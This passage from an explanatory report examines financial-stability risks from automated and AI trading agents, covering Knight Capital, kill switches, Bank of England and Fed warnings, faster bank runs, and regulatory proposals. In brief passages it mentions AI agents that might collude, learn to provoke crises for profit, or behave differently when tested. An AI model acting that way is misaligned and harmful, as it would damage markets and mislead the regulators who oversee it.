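Other rules are meant to stop faulty orders before they reach the market. Since 2011, the SEC has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes. The trading firm Knight Capital lacked such controls on 1 August 2012. It had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began to run an old, unused function. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

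Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, because those servers then ran the old function too. A kill switch, which cancels a firm's orders and blocks new ones, would have helped because staff could have used it without first finding the fault. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the 2011 rule.

EU rules in force since January 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, test their algorithms before use, monitor them in real time, and check each year that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Exchanges must provide test environments. In the United States, the futures regulator dropped a detailed 2015 proposal for automated trading and in 2020 adopted broader principles for exchanges.

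Even firms with such controls can disturb the market. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order. Share prices in several European countries briefly dropped. British regulators fined the bank almost £62 million.

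Limits on each firm do not cap the firms' combined trading. If 200 firms may each sell $25 million a minute, together they can sell $5 billion a minute without breaking a rule. That is more than Waddell & Reed's entire order in 2010. The required tests also miss combined effects, because each firm tests its algorithm without its competitors' real ones. An algorithm could pass alone and still cause trouble in a group, like the three navigation services.

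No US or EU trading rule requires firms to show that their algorithms remain stable when run together. US exchanges and their most important members must test together once a year, but the test covers only whether they can keep trading from backup sites.

### From monitoring to kill switches

Central banks began discussing AI trading agents before such agents were common. In 2024, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that "deep trading agents" might collude or worsen volatility. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall said heads of trading would be held responsible if something went wrong.

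In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the committee warned that firms using similar models or data might build up similar positions and then have to sell them together in a crisis. An AI model might also learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely. But AI could also calm markets. Better risk management would leave fewer borrowers vulnerable to sudden price moves, and more personalized portfolios could make investors less alike. However, more personalized advice did not reduce losses in Kohli's simulation.

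In April 2025, when the assessment appeared, autonomous AI trading models did not seem to be widely used. The Bank of England planned to monitor them through surveys and supervision, and pointed to existing rules on market manipulation and senior managers' accountability. Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

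That committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected the charge in a letter published in April 2026, saying it was already running simulations focused on herding (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, announced a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents based on language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to compare these agents with programs that follow simple rules, find out what makes the agents' behavior correlated, and test ways to change that correlation. This could help distinguish herding caused by similar models from herding caused by similar instructions, though it could not show how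 much money real agents control.

On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve everything agents do (Breeden, 2026). She also asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She raised this as one of several ideas that the simulations could explore, although Seers (2026) reported it as a measure under consideration.

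A switch that stops all trading would be much like the existing circuit breakers, except that someone might use it before prices had fallen by 7%. A switch for AI agents alone could make a fall worse. Suppose agents want to sell $400 million of shares and buy $600 million, while everyone else wants to sell $600 million and buy $300 million. Sell orders exceed buy orders by $100 million. Switching off the agents would widen the gap to $300 million. Officials would need to know which orders come from agents and whether those agents are mostly buying or selling, and they would have little time to find out.

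Breeden also suggested that one bank might need to be able to take over another's basic services during a cyberattack. The bank taking over would need spare capacity, or the extra customers could overload it, as happened to Google's neighboring data centers in London in October 2026.

In November 2026, Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The previous year's reassurance was about current use, so this warning does not contradict it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and "multi-agent dynamics". It also says that the British financial system has been resilient, despite some amplification within markets.

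The same committee thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey of British financial firms, 80% of those that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support human decisions. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms and had conditional autonomy at 22%, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. These figures count firms regardless of their size or what their agents do, though a single large fund could matter more than many small ones, and an agent that answers customers' questions poses no risk to share prices.

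These speeches, surveys and assessments do not bind firms. Neither do the 12 practices for responsible AI adoption from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities that cannot make law. The binding rules still hold each firm responsible for its own systems, so a manager could comply with every rule while the firm's agent joined a general rush to sell.

### Faster bank runs

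Bank customers may soon have agents too. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed the consequences in his 16 November speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Agents could watch for better interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits within minutes, leaving banks and regulators little time to respond. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) points out that this scenario has not happened. Barr also warned about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026)).

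Large banks told the Federal Reserve that AI agents are already trying to act inside customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot always verify whose agent is acting or what the customer has allowed. Barr wants banks to check consent for each action and set technical limits on what agents can do, according to Now Finance's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). The article adds that about 87% of respondents to a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a major risk, though this figure measures concern about AI rather than the likelihood of a bank run.

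Bank runs were already fast without AI agents. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, roughly a quarter of its deposits. They tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank that morning. Agents could shorten a run from hours to minutes, but the damage also depends on how much money they control. For example, a bank that can quickly raise cash worth 15% of its deposits would survive if agents withdrew 10% of them, but would fail if they withdrew 20% and it could not borrow the difference.

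Deposit insurance, the main defense against runs, gives insured customers little reason to fear a bank's failure, but it would not stop an agent from moving money to earn a higher interest rate. The experience of money market funds also suggests that a rule for blocking withdrawals could cause the run it was meant to prevent, especially if agents can calculate when the block will apply.

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and customers' inertia as reasons agents will not empty banks any time soon. The technical hurdles are real, and some banks have restricted outside agents' access to accounts. Inertia is weaker protection, because a customer only has to overcome it once, to give an agent permission to move money.

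Two days after Barr's speech, the ECB published a study of a different danger, the dependence of banks and asset managers on the same few AI and cloud providers (Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026)). A fault at one provider could harm every firm that relies on it, even if the firms use its technology for different tasks (EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026)). This risk comes mostly from shared faults, not from agents reacting to one another. The study calls for better data, stronger oversight of important providers and changes to market safeguards.

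The EU already has binding law on the first kind of risk. Since January 2025, its financial authorities have been able to inspect technology providers that they classify as critical. Their first list named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain has a similar law. Neither law covers simultaneous selling by customers of different providers.

### Registers and licenses

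In a 2025 paper, Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller use the term "algorithmic collisions" for harm that arises when automated systems interact without their operators knowing about one another. They propose phasing in a register of such systems, licensing their use, and improving monitoring. With a register, a regulator could find out how many firms run the same kind of program. No one could have said how many hedge funds were doing so in 2007.

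Parts of a register of autonomous systems already exist in finance, but nobody has tried one that covers several industries. EU trading records identify the algorithm behind each order, and India's securities regulator decided in February 2025 that algorithms offered to small investors must be registered with an exchange. In 2015, the US futures regulator proposed registering more automated traders and giving officials easier access to their source code. Firms objected that their trade secrets could leak, and the regulator withdrew the plan in 2020.

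Source code would also reveal little about an agent built on a language model, because its behavior depends on its instructions, the news it reads and the developer's updates to the model. Entries listing the conditions under which each system acts would be more useful. In the invented crypto example, a list of customers' liquidation limits would have shown that a fall just below the lowest price would trigger $2 billion in forced sales. Such a list would be dangerous if it leaked, because traders could sell ahead of the forced sales, as they sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987.

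Licenses raise a harder problem, because a system's safety depends on how many others are running. If each navigation service corrects half of the excess traffic it detects, three services will bring the traffic back into balance, four will make it swing back and forth indefinitely, and five will make the swings grow. A regulator would have to refuse the fourth service, although it is identical to the first three, or order all of them to react less strongly. Refusing it favors established companies, while limiting reactions requires the regulator to estimate the combined reaction and update the limit whenever companies enter or leave.

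A simpler rule could require firms to vary their risk settings or spread out their trades, which worked better than adding model providers in Kohli's simulation. Firms might resist a setting that makes them sell later than their competitors.

### Asking the agents, and lending automatically

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that authorities build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of financial firms. An authority could then ask every firm's system how it would respond to an event such as a 5% fall in bond prices. The authority would add up the answers, calculate the further fall they would cause, and ask again.

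In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England gave about 50 firms a hypothetical market shock, asked what they would do, and then let them respond to one another's combined actions. The exercise was run by hand and took more than a year. Linked AI systems might run such an exercise in minutes and repeat it every day.

The answers might not be reliable. Breeden notes that some AI models behave differently when tested, and a firm could also tune its system to give reassuring replies. The questions could also become a shared signal. If authorities suddenly ask every firm's system about the failure of one bank, some may conclude that the bank is in trouble and withdraw their money. Authorities could hide the real question among many invented ones, though this would create more work for everyone.

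The second proposal is crisis lending that starts automatically under rules set in advance, because officials might need hours to agree on a loan, while AI agents can cause a run in minutes. In the earlier example from Danielsson and Uthemann's model, where all investors use AI, a crisis occurs whenever the system cannot survive losing 50% of them. If the system can survive losing 35% and the central bank promises to replace the funding of up to another 20%, the system can survive losing 55%. Almost no investor then has a reason to run, so the central bank may have to lend very little.

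This works only if investors believe the promise, and it causes problems even if they do. Firms that expect a rescue can borrow more and hold less cash, which makes the system weaker and the promise more expensive to keep. Automatic lending may also go to a firm that is bankrupt rather than short of cash. If lending starts when a price reaches a set level, a trader who would benefit could try to push the market to that level.

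Since 2021, the Federal Reserve has let approved banks and securities dealers borrow overnight against government bonds on request, at a rate it sets in advance. The Bank of England created a facility for pension funds and insurers in January 2025, but its officials decide when to open it. Lending against safe bonds up to a fixed amount would reduce the risk of supporting bankrupt firms, but it would help less in a run on firms whose assets are hard to value.

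### Rules on interaction outside finance

Some industries require companies to check how their automatic systems affect one another. Power grids use automatic schemes that can, for example, shut down a power station within a fraction of a second when an important line fails. A NERC standard in force since 2021 requires grid planners to check, at least every five years, that each scheme avoids harmful interactions with other schemes and protective equipment. The standard did not help in Virginia in July 2024, because it does not cover the backup systems inside customers' data centers.

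A 2016 EU regulation covers the large converter stations that connect high-voltage direct-current lines to the ordinary grid. If several stations are close together, the grid operator can require a study showing that they will not disturb one another or other nearby equipment. The owners of that equipment must contribute data and models, even if they are competitors.

In aviation, collision warning systems on two aircraft exchange messages so that they direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. International standards define these messages, so equipment from different manufacturers can work together. The arrangement depends on both crews following their systems' instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller's order to descend instead of its system's instruction to climb.

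The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule by requiring high-risk AI systems to withstand errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. But each provider assesses its own system, and the act does not require a joint test with another company's. Such a test is also harder to design for AI agents than for power equipment. A converter station stays in one place for decades and its neighbors are known, whereas an agent may first encounter another company's agent in the middle of a transaction.
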